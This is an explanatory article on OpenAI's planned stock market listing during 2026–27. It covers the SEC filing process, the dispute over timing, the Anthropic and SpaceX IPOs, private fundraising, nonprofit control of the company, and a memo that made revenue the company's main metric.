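Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it normally has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. OpenAI started this process in the first half of 2026. As of early December, it had not published a prospectus, and it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

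| Step | OpenAI's progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hire finance and investor relations staff | Two senior hires by January |
| Prepare audited accounts | Auditors had checked the 2025 accounts |
| Choose banks | Reportedly Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley |
| Send the SEC a confidential draft | Announced on 8 June |
| Answer the SEC's comments | Unknown |
| Publish the prospectus | Not yet |
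| Market the shares, set a price and allocate them | Not yet |
| Wait for the lock-up to end | Starts only after the IPO |

### Staff, banks and accounts

On 29 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was talking informally with banks and preparing to list in the fourth quarter. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market*, OpenAI had sped up its plans as competition with Anthropic intensified. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* reports that the Journal also thought a listing by the end of the year would be difficult.

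One obstacle was a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sought up to $134 billion. In May, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, as Fortune's *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026) reports.

By January, OpenAI had hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor as corporate business finance officer. Dale came from Block, the payments company formerly named Square, where he had worked with Sarah Friar. Gaylor, a former chief financial officer of the software company DocuSign, would oversee investor relations, the team that deals with shareholders and financial analysts. Both had worked at companies that reported their results publicly every quarter.

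The Journal also expected Altman to hand some duties to Simo as the listing approached. Altman had said that running a public company would be "really annoying" in some ways. Simo went on leave in April, so OpenAI had to prepare without her.

The prospectus must contain three years of audited accounts, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*. Companies with revenue below $1.235 billion can usually provide only two, but OpenAI had more than ten times that revenue in 2025. In April, Friar told the Associated Press that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example in how it measured revenue. This may be true of its accounts, but not of the annualized revenue it usually quotes, which accounting rules do not define.

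### The confidential filing of June

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had "recently" sent the SEC a confidential draft of Form S-1, the form companies typically use to register an IPO. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). That expectation was reasonable, since the press had already learned of its talks with banks and its March staff meeting. OpenAI added that it had not decided when to list, and that the draft gave it the option to list sooner.

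The announcement did not name any banks. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, cited people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and could list as early as the autumn. The draft may not have named the banks either, because guidance described in Cooley's *Corp Fin Issues New Guidance Further Accommodating Nonpublic Draft Registration Statements* allows a company to leave them out of its first draft and add them later.

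Such a draft is not legally a filing, though people usually call it a confidential filing. The company doesn't have to sign it, pay the registration fee or include its auditors' consent, according to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024). The company does have to promise to publish the draft before it markets the shares. Until then, it can correct mistakes or abandon the IPO without showing its accounts to competitors.

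The rules also help explain why OpenAI's announcement was so short. A company generally may not offer shares to the public until it files openly, even if it has submitted a confidential draft. OpenAI relied on Rule 135, which allows a brief notice of a planned offering. Announcing the draft carried a small risk, because the SEC warns that a public statement may affect whether the agency can refuse a freedom-of-information request for the document.

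The draft filing could require Amazon to buy its remaining $35 billion of OpenAI shares, even though it did not commit OpenAI to anything. Amazon had bought the shares by the end of July, so the filing may have helped OpenAI raise money long before it could sell shares to the public.

A confidential filing does not reliably indicate when a company will list. SpaceX filed confidentially in early April and was due to start trading on 12 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its draft on 1 June and sold shares in November.

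### What the SEC checks and outsiders cannot see

SEC staff read the draft and comment on parts that are unclear or seem to break the rules. For example, they might ask OpenAI how it calculates annualized revenue, or why it counts some of its Microsoft bill as marketing. The company then revises the draft, often more than once.

The staff can delay an IPO if they have reason to think the prospectus is incomplete or inaccurate, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Their approval doesn't guarantee that the prospectus is correct. The company and its advisers remain responsible for its accuracy.

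Until OpenAI publishes the prospectus, outsiders have to rely on leaks for its finances. They also do not know what OpenAI considers its main risks, which lawsuits it considers significant, how it would spend the money from the IPO, or how many votes the new shares would carry. Some companies give their founders shares with extra votes, which lets the founders keep control after selling most of the company.

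When OpenAI publishes the finished document, it will also have to release the confidential first draft and every revision, so readers will be able to see what changed after June. The SEC will publish its comments later, at least 20 business days after it clears the IPO, so the first buyers will have to decide without seeing them.

### From the prospectus to the first day of trading

A company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before its road show, the tour on which managers present the business to large investors. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* sets this as a condition for reviewing the draft in private. If OpenAI wanted to start its road show on 1 March 2027, it would have to publish by 14 February.

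The banks then ask investors how many shares they want and at what price, and collect the answers in an order book. The table shows a possible order book for the bakery's sale of 200,000 new shares.

| Price per share | Shares investors would buy | Money the bakery would raise |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 80,000 | $0.96 million |
| $11 | 150,000 | $1.65 million |
| $10 | 240,000 | $2 million |
| $9 | 400,000 | $1.8 million |

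The bakery raises the most at $10, the highest price at which it can sell every share. At $9, investors want twice as many shares as there are, and those who miss out may push up the price on the first day of trading. The bakery would raise $200,000 less than at $10, and the investors who got shares would benefit from any rise in the price.

The banks' fee is usually a percentage of the money raised, which gives them a reason to want a high price, but they sell the shares to their own clients, who want a low one. The banks recommend a price, and the company decides. In the first few days of trading, the banks may also buy shares to support the price, which can fall when they stop.

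Most IPO shares usually go to investment funds, pension funds and wealthy clients of the banks. On 8 April, Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would "for sure" reserve some for individuals. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI plans retail IPO share allocation, CFO says* (2026) quotes her explaining that AI companies need to earn trust and that the benefits should not go only to a "very small group".

Friar did not say how large this share would be. Individuals typically get 5% to 10% of an IPO, though Musk planned to give them up to 30% of SpaceX's, according to The Standard. If OpenAI sold $50 billion of shares, 5% to 30% would be $2.5 billion to $15 billion.

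Friar pointed to the private funding round, in which individuals invested $3 billion, three times what OpenAI had sought from them. But such sales are mostly limited to wealthy people, so their interest is weak evidence of what ordinary savers would do. Small investors would also need the IPO price to turn out to be reasonable in order to benefit from buying at it.

Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling their shares for a set period, typically 180 days. Without one, staff and early investors could flood the market with shares. Federal law doesn't set the terms of a lock-up, but the company has to disclose them, according to an archived SEC page.

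OpenAI would have an especially large number of locked-up shares. If it sold $50 billion of new shares at its March valuation of $852 billion, only about 5.5% of the company would trade at first. If existing shareholders later sold a tenth of their holdings, they would put $85 billion of shares on the market, more than the whole IPO.

Some companies therefore release the shares in stages or shorten the lock-up, partly to reward staff. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors, warns that this can weaken the legal rights of people who buy on the exchange. To recover losses caused by a false statement in the IPO papers, these buyers may have to prove that their shares came from the IPO. This becomes much harder once older shares are trading too.

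After an IPO, a company has to publish its results every quarter. The SEC proposed in 2026 to let companies report every six months instead, according to WilmerHale (2026). In May, Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026) reported that another SEC proposal would exempt large new companies from some of the strictest disclosure rules for up to five years. If the SEC adopts these changes, OpenAI would have to disclose less after an IPO than it would under the existing rules.

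### Why OpenAI wanted public money

OpenAI had already raised more from private investors ($122 billion) than SpaceX was seeking from its IPO (a little over $75 billion). But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised nine tenths of the $122 billion, and OpenAI could not count on them for another round of that size.

According to its July forecast, OpenAI would need more than $100 billion beyond what it had at the end of March. Friar told the Associated Press that the public markets are "much bigger than the private markets". A single IPO might not raise the full amount, but a listed company can sell more shares later. It can also borrow more easily through convertible bonds, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. AllMind AI's *OpenAI will allocate IPO shares to retail investors* lists convertible debt among the benefits OpenAI's management expected.

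Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had few other places to look for so much capital.

Another reason to list is that OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, worth $2.6 billion in the third quarter, which employees cannot turn into cash until they find a buyer. When OpenAI announced its draft in June, it was also planning a tender offer, in which a company arranges for buyers to purchase existing shares at a set price. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that employees could sell at the current valuation, while Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) describes the offer as a way for investors to sell.

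Tender offers let staff sell some shares without an IPO, but only when the company arranges them. After a listing and any lock-up, staff could generally sell whenever the exchange was open. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, suggests that the prospect of an IPO could also discourage people from leaving. Shares might be less useful for recruiting after the listing, because new employees would no longer get them at a pre-listing price.

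OpenAI could also use listed shares to buy other companies, keeping its cash for chips. Suppose it offers a start-up's owner $1 billion in shares. While OpenAI is private, the owner has to trust a valuation that a few investors negotiated, and may wait years to sell. If OpenAI were listed, the owner could look up the price and sell once any agreed waiting period ended. But if the share price halved, OpenAI would need twice as many shares to buy the same start-up.

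## The dispute over when to list

OpenAI's managers agreed that the company would eventually go public, but they did not always agree on when. During 2026 the expected date moved from the fourth quarter to the first half of 2027. Altman reportedly wanted at first to list sooner than Sarah Friar did, but in September he ruled out 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Whose view | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
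| April | Altman, according to The Information | As early as the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| April | Friar, according to The Information | Not in 2026 |
| Early June | Altman, to staff | Within the next year |
| 19 August | Friar, to staff | 2027, or sooner if business kept improving |
| 11 September | Altman, to Fortune | Not in 2026 |
| 4 November | Brockman, at a conference | Thought OpenAI would be ready in 2027 |
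| 1 December | OpenAI, according to the Financial Times | First half of 2027 |

### What Altman and Friar disagreed about

In April, The Information reported that Altman was pushing for a listing as early as the fourth quarter, while Friar thought OpenAI would not be organisationally ready that year, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026). She also doubted that OpenAI's slowing revenue growth could support Altman's plans to spend about $600 billion on servers.

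Friar saw another risk in the $122 billion funding round. Much of the money was due to come from Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell OpenAI cloud services and chips. If demand for AI weakened, OpenAI's sales could fall just when its biggest investors had less money to put in.

Delaying the listing would address some of these worries better than others. A company can hire accountants and improve its controls within months. But commitments to buy servers can last for years, and a delay would make them less risky only if revenue grew enough to cover them in the meantime.

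Altman reportedly left Friar out of several discussions about infrastructure and capital. If so, this was a problem for the listing, because a chief financial officer has to sign the final registration statement and defend the spending plans to investors. The account comes from a single outlet, and Friar's public remarks that month neither confirm nor contradict it. She was already explaining how OpenAI would reserve shares for individuals, but she could have done so even if she thought the listing was a year too early.

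### From the fourth quarter to 2027

Altman told staff on Slack that he expected an IPO "within the next year" and that many things could make it "sooner or later in that range", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). He wrote the message at about the time OpenAI announced its draft prospectus in June.

He said that if AI became able to create better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, "technology and the world may change in surprising ways", and OpenAI might be better off private during that time. But he also said the cost of its data centres could mean it needs money from public investors sooner.

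Taken literally, the message allowed a listing as late as about June 2027. A listing in the first half of 2027 would be a delay only compared with the fourth-quarter plan that reporters had described since January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* said that a slip to 2027 would surprise many people.

Bloomberg reported on 26 June that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO until 2027. The company apparently had to either wait or accept a lower price. Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*), 17% more than the March valuation. OpenAI had not yet held pre-IPO meetings with investors or set a date.

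SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the news. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its investors had bet that the listing was close.

On 19 August, Friar told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" and could list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026), citing CNBC. She said annualized revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter and annualized enterprise revenue had risen 50%. She told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race".

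Friar, who had reportedly thought in April that 2026 was too soon, was now leaving open a 2026 listing. Twenty-three days later, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, "I would say not 2026," adding that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year.

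Altman spoke a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic over safety. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post led to calls for companies to slow down.

In November, an interviewer asked Greg Brockman on stage whether OpenAI would be ready for an IPO in 2027, and he said he thought it would. *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (Xiao Yu, 2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, relays the exchange from a Reuters report. With less than two months until 2027, this was a rather cautious answer, and it did not commit OpenAI to a date.

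### SpaceX and Anthropic list first

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public in June. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the amount raised as $75 billion, while Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) gives it as $85.7 billion. The larger figure probably includes extra shares that the banks may sell when demand is strong, usually up to 15% of the offering. SpaceX's shares fell below the IPO price about a month after the listing.

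Anthropic disclosed its confidential draft a week before OpenAI did. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), an Associated Press article on Scripps News. The planned range had been $70 to $78. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts Anthropic's last private valuation, in May, at $965 billion.

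Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold about 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO.

| Anthropic's share price | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, 19 November | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| Highest price that day | $114.99 | 39% higher |
| Close, 19 November | Just over $97 | 17% higher |
| Early trading, 24 November | $82.78 | 0.3% lower |
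| Close, 4 December | $91.88 | 11% higher |

The first-day closing price comes from Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and the December price comes from EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*. The shares rose about 11% on 4 December, so they had been slightly below $83 the day before.

By early December, investors who got shares at the IPO price and kept them were ahead, while those who bought at the first trade had lost about 18%. This matters for Friar's promise to let individuals take part, because small investors who can't get shares in the IPO have to buy them on the exchange. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) cites Vanguard data showing that most of the investment firm's self-directed clients did not take part in Anthropic's IPO.

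The banks did little to stop the fall. Banks typically sell about 15% more shares than the company first issues. If the price drops, they support it by buying those shares back on the market. If the price rises, they take new shares from the company instead. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's banks had taken all 147 million extra shares by 20 November, so they had none left to buy back when the price fell below $83 four days later. At $83 each, the extra shares would bring the total Anthropic raised to about $93.5 billion.

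Whether $1.5 trillion was a good price depends on what people had expected. The Financial Times reported that early expectations were as high as $2 trillion. But before the IPO, one Anthropic shareholder had suggested aiming closer to $1 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Anthropic's listing showed that a large AI company could go public that autumn. It listed on a day when major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows, and its prospectus showed a loss of $104 billion in nine months, much of it a one-off charge. Investors were evidently not deterred by the loss, so OpenAI's own paper losses would not necessarily have kept buyers away.

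### The private round

While it waited, OpenAI looked for more private money. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion by mid-September, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. It formally sought a valuation between the two, then had to lower both the valuation and the amount it sought to raise.

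| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September | $30 billion sought | At least $1.4 trillion |
| Week before 30 October | $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 30 October | About $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| 1 December | Up to $9 billion still sought | $1.25 trillion |

After weeks of negotiation, OpenAI got a price only 4% above what investors had reportedly offered at the start. Some of them had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI had wanted to finish the funding round before Anthropic listed because the two companies draw on similar investors. It received the $11 billion, but not the rest, 13 days before Anthropic's first day of trading.

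The largest backers were likely to come from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. It resembles OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon and Nvidia, which both invest in the company and sell it computing. That arrangement had reportedly worried Friar.

By December the round was in some trouble. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 1 December that OpenAI had extended investors' deadline to commit. A financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. In March, by contrast, individuals had put in three times as much as OpenAI sought from them.

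Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, also attributes both cuts to limited interest from investors. But Altman told Semafor in the week of Anthropic's listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He may have been right about publicly traded shares, but OpenAI's were harder to sell and their price was high.

It is debatable how high OpenAI's proposed valuation was. At $1.25 trillion, it was about 36 times the $35 billion of revenue the company expected for 2026. Anthropic was worth roughly 40 times its past year's sales when its shares fell to the IPO price. If OpenAI counted sales through partners as Anthropic does, its valuation would be about 25 times revenue. But Anthropic was close to breaking even, while OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of sales.

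The exact valuation made little difference to how much of the company OpenAI gave up. If it sold $20 billion of shares, the new investors would own 1.6% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and 2% at $1 trillion. OpenAI probably cared more about the effect on the IPO, because a low private valuation would give public investors a reason to offer less.

### Whether safety explains the delay

Altman gave safety as his reason in September, but OpenAI was already considering 2027 in June. Friar's remarks to staff also came before Coxon's resignation. The public alarm in September may have made Altman more certain, but it can't have prompted OpenAI to consider 2027 in the first place.

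He had already mentioned his concern about fast-improving AI in the June message, which is some evidence that he did not invent it to explain a decision made for other reasons. But his explanation changed somewhat. In June he was thinking about the advantages of being private while the world changed unpredictably, whereas in September he spoke of work on safety and alignment, and of cooperation between the industry and governments.

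Anthropic is an awkward comparison for Altman. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, so the controversy was at least as much about that company, yet it listed about ten weeks later. This shows that the concern about safety did not make a listing impossible, though Altman may have been sincere, since two companies can judge the same risk differently.

In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) considers the safety fears valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would list when the business was ready, so safety was not the only condition he gave. He did not say what would have to change for a listing to become safe, so outsiders can't tell whether the timing in the first half of 2027 is based on progress on safety or on convenience.

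### Price, readiness, growth and falling shares

Valuation is the best-supported explanation for why OpenAI did not list in June. Dina reports that Altman was holding out for $1 trillion, and The Decoder points out that Anthropic's growth looked stronger and that listing then could have lowered OpenAI's valuation. By September, though, private investors were offering to invest at a $1.2 trillion valuation, so either Altman now wanted more, as OpenAI's own estimate of $1.5 trillion suggests, or something else was also delaying him.

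Friar's reported concern about readiness is harder to judge. OpenAI had audited accounts for 2025 and a draft prospectus by June, so it had clearly done some of the preparation. Anthropic began trading 171 days after announcing its draft, and SpaceX took much less time. At Anthropic's pace, OpenAI would have listed around 26 November. The delay is therefore not necessarily due to the regulator's review, although the regulator may have had more questions about OpenAI's draft than about Anthropic's.

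A company can have its accounts in order and still be unready to list. OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer in August. The $20 billion correction to its reported annualized revenue in October came from accounting methods, but a listed company would need to say which method it was using before investors traded on the number. No source says either delayed the IPO.

Weak growth would have been a much better reason to delay the listing in June than in September. Growth was slow in the first half of the year, which also lends some support to the doubts Friar reportedly had in April. But Altman ruled out a 2026 listing during OpenAI's best quarter of the year. Friar had said in August that continued improvement could bring the listing forward, and revenue kept rising through September. The pause in October and November came too late to have influenced Altman's statement.

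The fall in AI shares also came too late to explain why OpenAI gave up on listing in 2026. The Nasdaq reached its record close on 6 October, more than three weeks after Altman's interview, and had fallen 7.8% by the end of the month. The sell-off can, however, explain why investors reduced their commitments to the private round.

OpenAI may have contributed to the sell-off. AI shares dropped on 8 October after news that OpenAI's revenue was lower than previously thought, according to the headline of an earlier SiliconANGLE article that Deutscher links to. Doubts about OpenAI's finances and a weak market for AI shares are therefore not entirely separate explanations for the trouble with the round.

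Several of these reasons probably applied at once. If AI is changing quickly, OpenAI's future revenue is harder to predict, which makes it harder to agree on a price and to write a prospectus that stays accurate. OpenAI also had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so it could wait. "We don't feel pressure on that," Altman said of the listing.

That may be less true in 2027. The $11 billion that arrived in November would cover only about ten weeks of spending at the rate OpenAI's forecast implies for the end of 2026. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI improved. Altman would then face much the same choice he reportedly faced in June, between waiting and accepting a lower price, but waiting would cost more.

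## Whether a listing would change what OpenAI aims for

People who buy OpenAI shares in an IPO will own part of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that sells ChatGPT, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, will choose the company's directors. The foundation's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Shareholders may still influence the company in other ways, and by December 2026 OpenAI's managers had started preparing staff for shareholder scrutiny.

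### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the plan in 2025 under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

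The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The Foundation then held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The March 2026 funding round created new shares, which would have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22% if nothing else changed.

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which only it holds and which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors, so that control does not depend on that percentage. The bakery could similarly give a local charity one special share with the right to name the bakery's directors, whoever owned the other shares.

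OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, says that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation remains in control (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The Foundation's independence is also open to doubt because nine of its eleven directors sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves.

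### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the new structure if OpenAI met conditions that the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a signed memorandum. *Not For Private Gain*, a campaign whose organisers include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, has tracked those conditions since. The table draws on the campaign's September 2026 review (Not For Private Gain, 2026) and on *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of OpenAI.

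| Condition | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, on safety and security | The rule is in the company's charter, but critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
| The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model | The committee has formally requested two delays |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026 |
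| Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only manager on the board, but several others have business ties to OpenAI |
| OpenAI publishes a yearly report on its progress toward the mission | It had not published the first by September 2026 |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission | No such change is known |

The first condition matters most for a listing. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' interests against the public purpose, but this condition bars OpenAI's directors from doing so on safety and security. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it puts in that category. Prices, lobbying and how much ChatGPT offers free users probably fall outside it, so directors could weigh profit in those decisions.

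### What new shareholders could and could not force

Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). With nine directors on the board, they could remove at most three a year. The Foundation would then choose the replacements and could pick people with views similar to those of the directors removed.

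Such a vote would be hard to win. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation held 22%, about 86% of the other shareholders' votes would have to go against a director to reach two thirds of the total. The Foundation's share will shrink as OpenAI issues more stock, so removing a director will gradually become easier.

Investors cannot change the mission or sell the company without the Foundation's written consent. They also cannot make OpenAI release a model that the safety committee has stopped. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights and the Class N powers will survive the IPO. The memorandum is somewhat reassuring because those powers last as long as the Foundation holds the shares, but the Foundation's board may give them up.

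A listing would make it much easier for investors to sue directors for failing to balance profit and public purpose. Under Delaware law, investors normally need to own 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, which is about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's March valuation. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. Investors could sue on the grounds that directors had neglected the mission, or that they had neglected profits on a matter unrelated to safety.

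Investors' greatest power is probably their ability to refuse to buy shares. OpenAI expects to need far more capital than it has, and it pays its staff partly in shares, so its managers have a reason to avoid decisions they think will lower the share price, even if no shareholder can vote on them.

### What Musk's suit did and did not settle

Elon Musk's suit was the most serious legal challenge to OpenAI's change from a charity into a business that investors can own. A court dismissed it in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The dismissal removed an obstacle to the listing, but it did not settle whether the conversion was faithful to the charity's purpose, and the attorneys general can still enforce their own conditions.

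The trial produced some of the best evidence about how the nonprofit works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony counts against Weissman's view that the nonprofit never imposes anything. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether they came after the restructuring.

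Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help it supervise the company. If it has none, the safety committee's part-time directors have to rely mainly on the company for information.

The Foundation's tax filing valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to receive more shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI says the Foundation will get significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the Foundation its own reason to prefer speed over caution.

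### Brockman's memo of 3 December

Brockman told staff in a memo on 3 December that OpenAI's main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue". He said this was because OpenAI was going to become a public company and would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that revenue had stalled.

Time-discounted revenue is what future sales are worth today. A company would rather have $100 now than in two years, because it can use the money in the meantime and because the later sale may never happen. The usual formula is:

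present value = revenue ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here t is the number of years until the money arrives, and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which each year of waiting lowers the money's value. Suppose OpenAI can build either a feature that brings in $100 million after six months or a larger one that brings in $150 million after two years.

| Discount rate | $100 million in six months | $150 million in two years |
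|---|---|---|
| 10% | $95 million | $124 million |
| 31% | $87 million | $87 million |
| 50% | $82 million | $67 million |

The quicker project ranks higher if the rate is above about 31%. The published parts of the memo don't include the rate, so it is unclear how strongly the measure favours quick projects. Brockman separately instructed that most projects should aim for a shorter period, "like six months", because "two years is an eternity in AI".

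The risk that a product becomes obsolete can justify choosing the six-month project even at a low discount rate. If there is a 40% chance that a competitor makes the two-year feature worthless, the feature's expected revenue is only $90 million, and the six-month project is worth more at any discount rate.

The number of users was no longer OpenAI's main goal. According to Constantin, Brockman called weekly users one of the "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". He wanted employees to consider a project's direct effect on revenue before starting it.

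The memo made exceptions for some long-term work. OpenAI would keep investing in AI drug development. Its most sustained investment would be in keeping its general reasoning models among the best, according to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng. Brockman called these models "the most important foundation of two-year revenue", as quoted in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026). So he justified at least part of the long-term research by the revenue it would bring.

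The measure counts sales rather than profit, so a project that brings in $100 million and costs $120 million would rank above one that brings in $80 million and costs $20 million. Brockman partly addressed this by saying that revenue also depends on using compute efficiently. But OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of sales, so leaving out costs was a strange choice. Investors would also find the measure hard to compare with other companies' results, because it is not a generally accepted metric, as Yildirim (2026) points out in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*.

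### What had changed since Simo's March message

Simo and Brockman both thought a large audience was not enough. In March, Simo's version of the "second step" was to turn ChatGPT's users into high-compute users. Brockman's goal, time-discounted revenue, was broader. An advertisement below a recipe counts toward it just as a subscription for an accountant's agent does, so the memo does not require ChatGPT to become a tool for work.

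Simo described the customers she wanted as heavy users of compute, whereas Brockman wanted OpenAI to get more revenue from the compute it had. His approach was a sensible correction after a year of rising costs.

Brockman also explicitly connected the new priority to the listing, which Simo's published remarks did not do. The memo is therefore the best evidence that the prospect of public shareholders was already affecting how OpenAI chose its projects. The IPO may not have been the only cause, since missed sales targets and reluctant private investors would also lead managers to ask for quick revenue.

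Brockman was ranking business metrics in the memo, so it does not establish Yildirim's conclusion that safety was not OpenAI's key priority before the IPO. He also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". But he gave them a number to increase and a deadline of about six months, and the published passages are less specific about which pressures to resist.

### The case for public markets

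Supporters of a listing expect it to make OpenAI more disciplined and more open. Brockman made the argument about discipline when he told staff to "lean into" pressures that go with "running a disciplined business". A company that has to explain its results regularly may find it harder to keep paying for something as expensive as Sora. But OpenAI closed Sora while still private, so public shareholders are not the only source of discipline.

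The argument about disclosure is stronger. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Much of this became public only through the Musk trial. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine his dealings in connection with the IPO. A prospectus has to describe significant transactions in which a director or senior manager has a material interest, and a listed company has to report them every year.

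Securities law is meant to make companies tell investors what affects their money. A prospectus would probably mention the risk of a serious AI accident, but OpenAI might not have to say which models the safety committee delayed or what the committee was told about an incident. Those facts are more likely to appear in the yearly mission report that the attorneys general required, which OpenAI must produce whether or not it lists.

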